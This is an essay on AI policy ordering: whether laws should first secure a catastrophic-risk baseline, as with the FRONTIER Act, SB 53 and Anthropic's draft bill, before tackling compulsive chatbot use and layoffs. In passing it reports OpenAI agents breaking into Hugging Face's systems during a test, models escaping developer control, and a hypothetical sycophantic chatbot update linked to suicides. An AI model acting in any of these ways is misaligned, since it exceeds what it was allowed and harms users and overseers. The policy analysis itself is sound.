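# Whether AI policy should secure minimum safety before broader goals

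## The question and its terms

Governments are writing laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for different purposes. Some of these laws are meant to stop AI systems from helping to kill thousands of people. Others deal with teenagers who cannot stop using chatbots, or with clerks whose work a program now does. Lawmakers have limited time and staff and can agree on only so much, so they argue about whether to secure a minimum of protection against catastrophe before turning to other goals.

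Suppose a legislature has time to pass only one AI law this year and has two bills ready. The narrow bill deals only with catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models. It requires companies to test those models and report serious incidents, and it lets a regulator halt a dangerous one. The broad bill includes all of this and adds limits on chatbots for minors and help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The case for the narrow bill is that these additions take months to draft, attract opponents who don't object to the rest, and give the regulator more to enforce with the same staff. Choosing the broad bill may therefore leave the legislature with no law at all by the end of the year, but choosing the narrow one makes minors and displaced workers wait for help, possibly for years.

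The United States Congress is close to this position. In mid-September 2026 the House had one week left to act before it broke for the midterm elections, according to the public radio station WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Democrats then won both chambers, and they will likely press for laws on data centers, frontier model safety, cybersecurity, workers' welfare, civil rights and national security, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Those laws would have to pass through committees, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. By early December, lawmakers still had no clear consensus on which ideas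 belonged in a final law, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

The idea that a legislature has room for only one AI law fits Congress much better than it fits the states. State legislatures took up more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to a count cited in *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026).

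### The baseline and the wider aims

A baseline, or minimum safety threshold, is the minimum level of protection against catastrophic harm from AI that a policy requires. For example, a policy might bar companies from releasing a model until outside evaluators have found that it gives an untrained person no real help in making a biological weapon. The baseline is the level of protection, not the law meant to achieve it. A law requiring companies to publish safety plans may reduce the risk to the required level, or it may not reduce the risk at all.

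Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass death, of damage on the scale of billions of dollars, or of loss of human control over AI systems. A model that guides a terrorist group through making a pathogen would be a clear case. Legislators need a more precise definition when they draft bills. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrow bill, in the House. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In that incident, the model must help with certain weapons, carry out a cyberattack or a violent or acquisitive crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

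The bill's wording matters for the dispute about order. Escape from control counts only where it could lead to the deaths or the damage, whereas many people who worry about AI would call a lasting loss of control a catastrophe even before it harmed anyone. The words "in a single incident" also exclude harm that builds up case by case, so the definition would not cover two hundred separate suicides in which a chatbot played a part, or a million lost jobs. The line between catastrophic risk and everything else therefore does not simply follow the total amount of suffering, and people who would start with present harms can fairly complain when anyone talks as if it did.

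A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Examples include the newest flagship models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. A bank's credit-scoring program is not a frontier model, even if it treats applicants unfairly.

The wider aims are the goals of AI policy beyond the baseline. Curl and Rozenshtein sort the harms of AI into six groups: misinformation, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. Catastrophic risk falls mostly under security threats, so the wider aims cover the other five groups and part of that one. The argument about order centers on two of these aims, limiting compulsive use and managing job displacement.

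Compulsive use is use of an AI product that a person finds hard to limit and that harms sleep, relationships, work or health. One example is a student who talks to a companion chatbot until three every morning and then sleeps through class. The Kids Online Safety Act, a proposed US federal law, similarly defines "compulsive usage" of online platforms as persistent and repetitive use that significantly affects a major life activity, such as sleeping, learning or working (GovInfo). Whether use is compulsive depends on how it affects the rest of a person's life, so someone who spends five hours a day with a chatbot but sleeps, works and sees friends as before does not meet the definition.

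Job displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or entry-level openings because AI does the work. Lost openings are easy to miss because no one is dismissed. For example, an insurance company displaces workers if it processes claims with AI and stops hiring trainees.

Connecticut has combined both aims with some frontier safety provisions in one law, Senate Bill 5, which took effect as law on May 27, 2026, according to the law firm Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*. Operators of companion chatbots may not use manipulative techniques to keep minors engaged, such as encouraging them to withdraw from family and friends, according to *SB 5 in Five*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). Employers that announce a mass layoff or a plant closing must tell the state's Labor Department whether the layoffs relate to their use of AI, but this duty would not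 cover the insurance company above. The frontier provisions protect employees who report catastrophic risks but, as FPF points out, do not require developers to publish safety frameworks or report incidents. Because the law covers many subjects but does little about catastrophic risk, it is weak evidence that a legislature can do everything at once.

"Safety" has several meanings, so the word alone is not enough to sort aims into the baseline and the broader goals. Engineers who design aircraft or nuclear plants have long used it for protection from physical harm. For AI, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, would extend it to psychological harm, but not to systemic harms such as discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms, because existing methods of risk assessment cannot handle them. On their account, compulsive use could well be a safety problem, while economic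 harm belongs to the larger subject of ethical AI. They report that a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit went further and included labor market disruption among the harms by which to assess AI safety. If safety is defined that widely, "safety first" excludes almost nothing. The baseline is narrower than all of these definitions because it covers only catastrophe.

Pre-emption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A bill in Utah would have made large AI developers report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, according to the news site Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties of that kind, though it spared state laws that protect minors. In November Trahan's office changed the clause so that state laws more protective than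 the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lawyers call this a floor. Representative Sara Jacobs described another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A legal floor leaves states free to demand more, but it may still lie well below the baseline, because a law can set a floor without providing enough protection.

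### Four meanings of "first"

People who say that safety should come first can mean at least four things, and they often shift between them within an argument.

They can mean first in time, as when one law is passed before another. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called it "only the first step" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). What comes first in time need not be more important, since legislators often pass the easy bill before the important one.

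Putting safety first can mean giving it priority in resources, so that it gets most of the money, staff and attention. Suppose a new AI agency has a hundred employees and assigns eighty to frontier models and twenty to chatbots. Frontier models have priority in this sense because they get most of the staff, even though both jobs start on the same day.

Safety can also have priority in conflict, which means that it wins when two aims clash. Suppose a rule to protect minors orders chatbot companies to delete teenagers' conversations after thirty days, while a rule against catastrophic misuse orders them to keep all conversations for a year so that investigators can trace an attack. No company can obey both. Similar clashes do occur. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology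 companies, complained of laws that demand age verification while restricting the personal information needed for it. Priority in conflict guides a regulator only when aims clash.

Safety can also come first as a condition, so that no model is released until it passes a test. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill that works this way, the MONITOR Act, which would require developers of advanced models to get approval before each release. This condition applies to companies and does not determine the order in which a legislature takes up its bills. A broad bill can include it as easily as a narrow one.

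A senator can accept one of these and reject another. Suppose she wants a release test for frontier models and would hold every company to it, but knows that the frontier bill will not have the votes before the autumn, while a bill on chatbots for minors has them in March. If she votes for the chatbot bill in March, she accepts safety first as a condition and rejects it as an order in time. These positions are consistent, because the test restricts what companies may release, while her March vote depends on what the Senate can pass then. A colleague who accuses her of not taking catastrophe seriously has confused the order in which she passes bills with the conditions she would place on companies.

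Priority can also be stricter or looser. Under strict priority, no gain in a lower aim can justify any loss in the higher one. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after dictionary order, in which every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. Under weighted priority, the higher aim counts for more, but a large enough gain in a lower aim can outweigh it. In the case of the teenagers' conversations, an official following the strict rule keeps the records for the year even if they would hardly ever help to trace an attack, while one following the weighted rule compares how much they would help with how much harm the stored conversations could do.

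The FRONTIER Act seems to lean to the weighted side. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, it treats mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that wording, a model with great enough benefits could be allowed to carry a greater risk.

Strict priority for safety would be fanatical if it applied to every possible reduction in catastrophic risk, because some further precaution is always available and governments would never get to their broader goals. It is milder if it applies only until protection reaches a required baseline, after which governments weigh their aims against one another as usual. How mild it is in practice depends on how high the baseline is and whether anyone can tell when a government has reached it.

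### The positions and where they part

There are three main positions. The first is that governments should secure the baseline before they spend scarce time, staff and agreement on the wider aims. The second is that they should start with the harms people suffer now, such as compulsive use and lost work, and turn to possible catastrophes from there. The third is that they should pursue all the aims at once, in one broad law or several laws side by side.

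Hardly anyone in the debate thinks mass death matters less than lost sleep. Much of the disagreement is about facts and forecasts, and it centers on four points.

One question is whether the aims compete at all. A committee that spends an hour on layoffs has less time for pathogens, but different people can also do the work. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. The case for making one aim wait for another holds if the same few staff, votes and weeks have to serve every aim, but it mostly fails if the work can be divided this way.

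People also disagree about whether the broader goals can wait. The usual reason for dealing with a catastrophe early is that it may be impossible to undo. But a student cannot get back years lost to a chatbot either, and a graduate who misses the first job may never fully catch up. How much harm a delay does depends on how long it lasts, how fast the harm grows, and how much of it later help can repair.

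People with identical values can also disagree about which order of laws can pass, because that is a political forecast. A broad bill can attract supporters who would not have backed a bill on catastrophic risk alone, but it can also attract more opponents. The Great American AI Act, a broad House draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Someone who cares only about catastrophe might still back a broad bill if it were more likely to pass, and someone who cares mostly about chatbots might back a narrow one to make a later chatbot law easier to pass.

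The hardest question is whether the baseline can be reached. If no test can show that a model is safe enough, or if companies build new models faster than regulators can examine them, a rule that the wider aims must wait for the baseline would make them wait forever. Delay alone can have much the same effect for a while. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait given the pace of AI. Anyone who puts the baseline first therefore needs to say what governments should do for the student and the clerk in the meantime, and when to stop waiting.

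## How a minimum safety threshold is defined

A government can know it has reached its baseline only if someone has written down how much protection is enough. A threshold can be based on how many people a model might kill, how likely that is, what the model can do, how much computing went into it, or whether an outsider has tested it. Most laws combine several kinds of threshold, with one determining which companies are covered and another determining what those companies must report or when the government may stop a model.

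### Five kinds of threshold

A harm threshold sets the amount of damage that counts as a catastrophe. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets it at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. With these numbers, a company knows what it has to prevent, and after an accident almost anyone can check whether the harm reached the threshold. But the threshold excludes smaller harms and near misses. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that under a draft bill from Anthropic with the same numbers, the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. By early November 2026, none of the incidents that leading AI companies had recently disclosed had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, according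 to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

A risk threshold adds a probability. SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk of those harms but doesn't specify how unlikely they must be, and no precaution can reduce the chance of fifty deaths to zero. For major industrial activities, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator of workplace safety, proposed a limit in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It would treat the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The weakness of such a limit is that the estimate will leave out any kind of failure that nobody thought of.

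Because probabilities are so hard to estimate, AI companies rely mostly on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two levels. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. In cybersecurity, for example, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Anthropic also has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it gives significant help with known weapons to people with only basic technical training, and CB-2 if it gives such help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. A model can be dangerous without reaching the upper level. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports that Mythos 5 without safeguards could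 significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not reach CB-2.

Capability thresholds miss dangers that depend on a model's surroundings. A model becomes more dangerous if thieves copy it or a hospital connects it to drug pumps, even though its capabilities stay the same.

Compute thresholds are cruder. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it over the threshold, although its abilities would hardly differ.

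Counting operations is useful because a company can do it before training begins, when there is no model to test. But the count misses small specialized models, such as one trained mostly on the genomes of viruses, and it leaves out the computing a finished model uses to solve problems. Anthropic (2026) also uses 10^25 operations in its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for federal law, but concedes that dangerous models may come to need less computing and that a capability threshold may then make sense. The framework would cover only developers that also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Those conditions capture Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A newcomer with little revenue and a research budget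 of $900 million would be exempt, no matter how capable its model was.

A procedural threshold is met when a developer has taken a required step. Under Anthropic's framework, each covered developer would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. An agency could act if the evaluation had not taken place, if the evaluator was not independent or qualified, or if the evaluator had too little time or access. Officials can check all this without being able to judge the model themselves. However, a company can complete every step and still release a dangerous model, especially if it hires the least demanding evaluator. The framework therefore also includes a non-numerical risk threshold, under which the agency could act if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

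Governments can also block model releases without stating a threshold. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Companies can't prepare to meet criteria they haven't seen, and the public can't tell how much protection those criteria provide.

A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical. On September 1, 2026, in its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two days later it began rolling Astra out to selected customers, AFP reported. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, according to the Free Press Journal, and Axios reported that only a small group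 of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The threshold determined which protections Astra needed and who could use which version. A law that used the same threshold but forbade any release until a regulator had approved the safeguards would be much stricter.

### A minimum followed by trade-offs

The HSE's model is a complete example of setting a minimum first and then making trade-offs. The HSE developed it for nuclear power stations and later extended it to industrial risks in general. It divides risks into three regions, with annual figures as guidelines.

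The HSE classes the highest risks as intolerable and rules them out whatever the benefits, except for extraordinary reasons. A risk is intolerable if it gives a worker more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, or a member of the public more than 1 in 10,000. The limit for the public is lower because others impose the risk on them. A chance below 1 in 1,000,000 a year is broadly acceptable for both groups, and the HSE does not usually press for further reductions. Risks in between are tolerable only if the operator has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. Under *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal ruling, an operator may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

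Suppose a chemical plant has 200 neighbors, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there. That risk is within the limit for the public but well above the broadly acceptable level, so the plant may operate if it takes every reasonably practicable precaution. A new valve would halve the risk, preventing an average of 0.005 deaths a year, or 0.1 over twenty years. In 2001 the HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so the valve's benefit is worth about £100,000. If the valve costs £150,000, the plant must install it, because the cost is higher than the benefit but not grossly so. The owners could refuse a valve that cost £5 million. If each neighbor's risk were 1 in 5,000 a year, the plant would be above the limit and would have to reduce the risk or close, whatever the cost.

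So safety has strict priority when the risk is above the limit and heavily weighted priority when it is below. This answers the common objection that governments would stop working to prevent catastrophe once they met a baseline for AI. Under the HSE's model, they would have to keep reducing the risk but could start to consider the cost of each reduction. The FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against catastrophic risk, as Trahan's office describes it, has no such upper limit.

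The HSE's model is less useful for deciding which AI policies should come first. It is a method for weighing the safety of a plant against the cost of making it safer, and it doesn't cover how a government should divide its staff between work on frontier models and work on layoffs.

### Why AI has no comparable figures

The HSE can use figures like 1 in 1,000 because Britain has counted deaths at work for generations. For disasters too rare to count, engineers estimate the risk from how often each part fails. If a cooling pump and its backup each fail once in every 100 times they are needed, and the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 10,000 times.

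AI has no such record. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and five companies working on frontier models for three and a half years add up to 17.5 company-years. When something has not happened in *n* years of observation, statisticians can be 95 percent confident only that its yearly probability is below about 3/*n*, which for AI is 3/17.5, or about 17 percent. So even if no catastrophe has happened so far, the record alone can't rule out a rate of one every six years at each company. Supporting the HSE's figure of 1 in 5,000 in the same way would take about 15,000 company-years without a catastrophe, and the companies would have to keep building similar models throughout.

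Estimating risk from the failure rates of individual parts doesn't help much either, because a language model has no components like pumps whose failure rates are known. Its safeguards may also fail together, since an attacker who gets past one will try the same method on the next and, unlike rust or metal fatigue, will adapt.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies first decide how much risk is too much, use that to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model. A risk threshold might require that a model not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider such thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they deal directly with the harm people care about,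 but harder to evaluate reliably. In their view, regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the acceptable level of risk, and risk thresholds should play a larger role as risk estimates improve.

The proposal is sensible, but it only moves the uncertainty to an earlier step. Someone still has to judge whether a model with a certain ability raises the risk by one percentage point or ten, and nobody has the data to show which is right. The proposal does put that assumption in writing, so others can dispute it.

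Since then, rule-makers have mostly taken up the second half of the advice. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) has companies define their own risk tiers, chiefly in terms of capabilities, and decide what is acceptable. In the United States, a House draft from June 2026 includes a definition of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the US House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. ARI wants the federal government to hold every company's safety framework to minimum standards. But the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation covered pre-emption of state laws in far more detail than threshold definitions or measurement methods. That is a serious gap, because without those definitions and methods nobody can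 say what protection the states would get in exchange for giving up their own laws.

### The triggers in three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As in the FRONTIER Act, the deaths or damage must result from a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. This definition determines which risks a company must address in its published safety framework.

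SB 53 sets a separate threshold for reporting. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the governor's office within 15 days, according to the public broadcaster KQED, which covered the bill before it became law. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, both count if they cause death or injury. Anthropic's framework would be stricter about theft, counting it even if nobody has been hurt. That seems right, because weights can't be recalled once someone has copied them.

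The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, was stricter than California's SB 53 in that it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But it set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, twice California's number. Later amendments removed the ban and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk and its compute and revenue thresholds. The amended act still has a shorter reporting deadline than SB 53, requiring companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

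Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, groups Illinois's SB 315 with the other two laws as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*). He says such laws were meant to make companies disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, so that legislators could write more precise rules once the risks were clearer. The three laws may therefore help show whether a state has reached the baseline, but they do not guarantee that it has.

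### "A single incident" in two hard cases

Suppose that 60 people in different cities kill themselves over a year after long conversations with the same chatbot, and investigators trace all the deaths to one update that made it agree with whatever users told it. Each death is a separate event, so on the ordinary reading no single incident killed more than 50 people. A lawyer could argue that the release of the update was a single incident that caused all 60 deaths. Insurers have fought over similar wording. After the World Trade Center attacks, the leaseholder claimed for two occurrences while his insurers said there had been one, and in 2004 American juries decided it both ways, depending on the contract.

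Even if the lawyer won this point, the deaths would probably fall outside SB 53. The chatbot did not help make a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape anyone's control, and encouraging a suicide is not generally murder.

One reason to treat these deaths differently from an engineered pandemic is that the company and the courts can learn of the danger from the first few, before there are fifty, whereas a pathogen may kill thousands before anyone can respond. But this assumes that someone notices the pattern. According to the World Health Organization, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, so if a chatbot had 100 million users, about 9,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect. Sixty more deaths would raise that total by less than one percent, and investigators could identify them only by reading the conversations case by case.

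Suppose a company dismisses 30,000 people in one day because AI can do their work. This is a single incident on any reading. If they earned $60,000 each, together they lose $1.8 billion a year, but SB 53 counts damage to property, which does not include lost wages. Deaths caused by the layoff are harder to exclude. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) found that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs. If 4 in 1,000 of the dismissed workers would normally die in a year, or 120 people, a 50 percent increase would add 60 deaths. These workers may differ from the men in Pennsylvania, but the layoff could plausibly kill more than 50 people.

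The layoffs would still not count, because the AI did the work its owner wanted and nothing on SB 53's list. Removing the words "in a single incident" would therefore help cover the chatbot deaths but not the layoffs. Legislators could cover the deaths by counting all the harm from one defect within a year and adding encouragement of self-harm to the list. To cover the layoffs, they would have to treat the ordinary, intended use of a lawful product as a catastrophe, which would change the law's purpose.

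### Anthropic's draft bill and the dispute over it

The reaction to Anthropic's draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, shows that agreement on the numbers doesn't settle how a threshold should work. The company was circulating the draft in Congress in September 2026, and Politico published it on October 16. The draft puts much of the June framework into legal language. That framework focuses on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

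Under the draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each company and its models. The company could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and stem from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Automated research is not among these grounds for suspension.

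Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. According to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the draft was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

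*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who argued that the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. State courts can now order a company to stop doing something dangerous, and the bill would remove that power where the danger is a catastrophe from a frontier model. The federal power that replaced it would be hard to use. Commerce would have to show in detail why nothing short of suspension would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not defer to its findings. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, but the draft would not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

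States have already tried to use the power that Calvin wants to keep. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, eight states are suing OpenAI and have asked a court to halt further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards are in place. Nobody knows whether the court will agree, so Calvin's claim that the bill would make it harder to stop a model is plausible but unproven.

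There is also an argument for a high bar. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He noted that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit emergency powers if they expected a president to abuse them. Anthropic has reason to worry about that, since the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But this argument supports review by a judge more than the rest of the draft. It doesn't justify letting evaluators certify themselves without a license, which Bullock expects would lead them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

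Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft but conceded several points. He said the company would revise the pre-emption language to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in rules on shutting down a model. On suspension, he wanted courts to apply a meaningful standard but agreed that it must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He pointed out that the thresholds came from California law, though he thought it was probably time to reconsider them.

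His point about California is accurate but proves little, because the same threshold of fifty deaths is much harder to meet in Anthropic's draft than in SB 53. In SB 53, the numbers help determine which risks a company must describe publicly, and a company can describe a risk that is still remote. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to prove to a judge that harm on that scale was imminent.

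During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cimino says the draft requires companies to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, therefore goes too far when he argues that such an incident would not trigger anything under the thresholds because it caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage. But to suspend the model, Commerce would have had to show that something far worse was about to happen.

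On November 30 Amodei published a new outline for legislation that moved away from the draft on both points. Federal law would set minimum requirements that states could exceed, and the government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes these limits as mandatory safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models. The government would have to show that a model had a dangerous ability and that its safeguards had not kept up, but would no longer have to prove that fifty people were about to die. Evaluators have a better chance of testing the new standard, provided that Congress or an agency first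 decides which abilities and safeguards count.

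## The case for securing the baseline first

Most people who would put the baseline first fear that a company will build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work, and that nobody will be able to control it. That would be much worse than the fifty-death threshold in California's SB 53. No later government could repair the mistake, so they want laws against it before laws on anything else.

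### A plan in three phases

In 2024, the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan for securing minimum safety first. It divides policy into three phases, called Safety, Stability and Flourishing.

In the Safety phase, countries would immediately pass laws and set up regulators to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Developers could not use AI systems to improve other AI systems, or build systems that can break out of the computers they run on. They would have to show in advance that a system stays within known limits, and keep its general abilities below superhuman level. Anyone training a model above a certain size would need a license. A regulator could stop a training run or revoke the license, and cloud companies would need a way to switch off a model in an emergency.

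In the Stability phase, countries would create international institutions to keep these limits in place despite secret projects by states or private groups and rivalry between governments. In the Flourishing phase, scientists would learn to measure intelligence and to design powerful AI that stays under human control. People could then use this AI against disease and poverty.

The research in the last phase may take decades, and it is worthless if a company builds an uncontrolled superintelligence in the meantime, so the ban has to come first. But separate national bans probably won't last 20 years, because a government that suspects its rival of cheating has a strong reason to cheat too. The research therefore needs the international institutions as well as the ban. National laws come before a treaty because one country can pass them alone and because, according to ControlAI's *The Direct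 Institutional Plan*, they build the consensus and pressure that a treaty needs.

The step from national laws to a treaty is the weakest part of the plan. A government may refuse to hold back its own companies until it knows its rivals will do the same, in which case the Safety phase can't begin until part of the Stability phase is in place. ControlAI has tried to deal with this in a British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. The bill would ban the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to seek a global ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. However, it can't require China or the United States to agree to one.

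*A Narrow Path* also supports the baseline-first view less directly than its phases suggest. The phases set an order among measures on superintelligence, and the last is about building safe AI rather than about chatbots for minors or layoffs. A legislator could accept the whole plan and still vote for a chatbot law now, unless she thought the two competed for the same votes, staff or time.

### An off switch before a halt

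Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, have a similar goal but ask for less at first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Countries could build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere and eventually use them (Off Switch and Halt). The American government could race to build superintelligence and try to control AI worldwide (US National Project). Governments could leave companies mostly alone (Light-Touch), or keep each other's AI weak by threatening to sabotage it (Threat of Sabotage). Barnett and Scher rate the risks of each as follows, where "lock-in" means a lasting harmful regime such as a global dictatorship.

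| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are judgments, not calculated results. Even on these ratings, the halt is no better than Light-Touch at preventing lock-in. Barnett and Scher also concede that a halt would be hard to implement, would slow AI's benefits and would not be a complete strategy.

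In May 2025 Barnett and Scher saw too little political will for a halt, so their main request was that humanity "preserve the option to halt". They use "off switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. A government might need a register of large data centers, the legal power to close one, and inspectors who can check whether other countries have closed theirs. Governments could have these without committing to use them, and they would also help against terrorists, so Barnett and Scher expect support from people who doubt that AI will escape control. But governments have to build the off switch before they need it, because it would be too late to start looking for the data centers once they had decided to close them.

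The off switch also means that a legislature could finish its part in securing the baseline. A halt might last for decades, but Congress could pass the necessary laws and fund the inspectors in a few years, then turn to chatbots and layoffs while the inspectors worked. Congress could therefore put the baseline first without making the student and the clerk wait until someone has worked out how to control superintelligence.

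MIRI researchers have since drafted a treaty for the halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop dangerous advances but preserve access to current, safe applications, so a hospital could keep the AI it already uses. The researchers think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

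### Bostrom's rule

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally for putting survival first, because the future could contain so many people that losing it would be far worse than reaching it late. He focused on existential risk, which covers both extinction and a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He estimated that cutting this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years to a utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being, including that of people not yet born.

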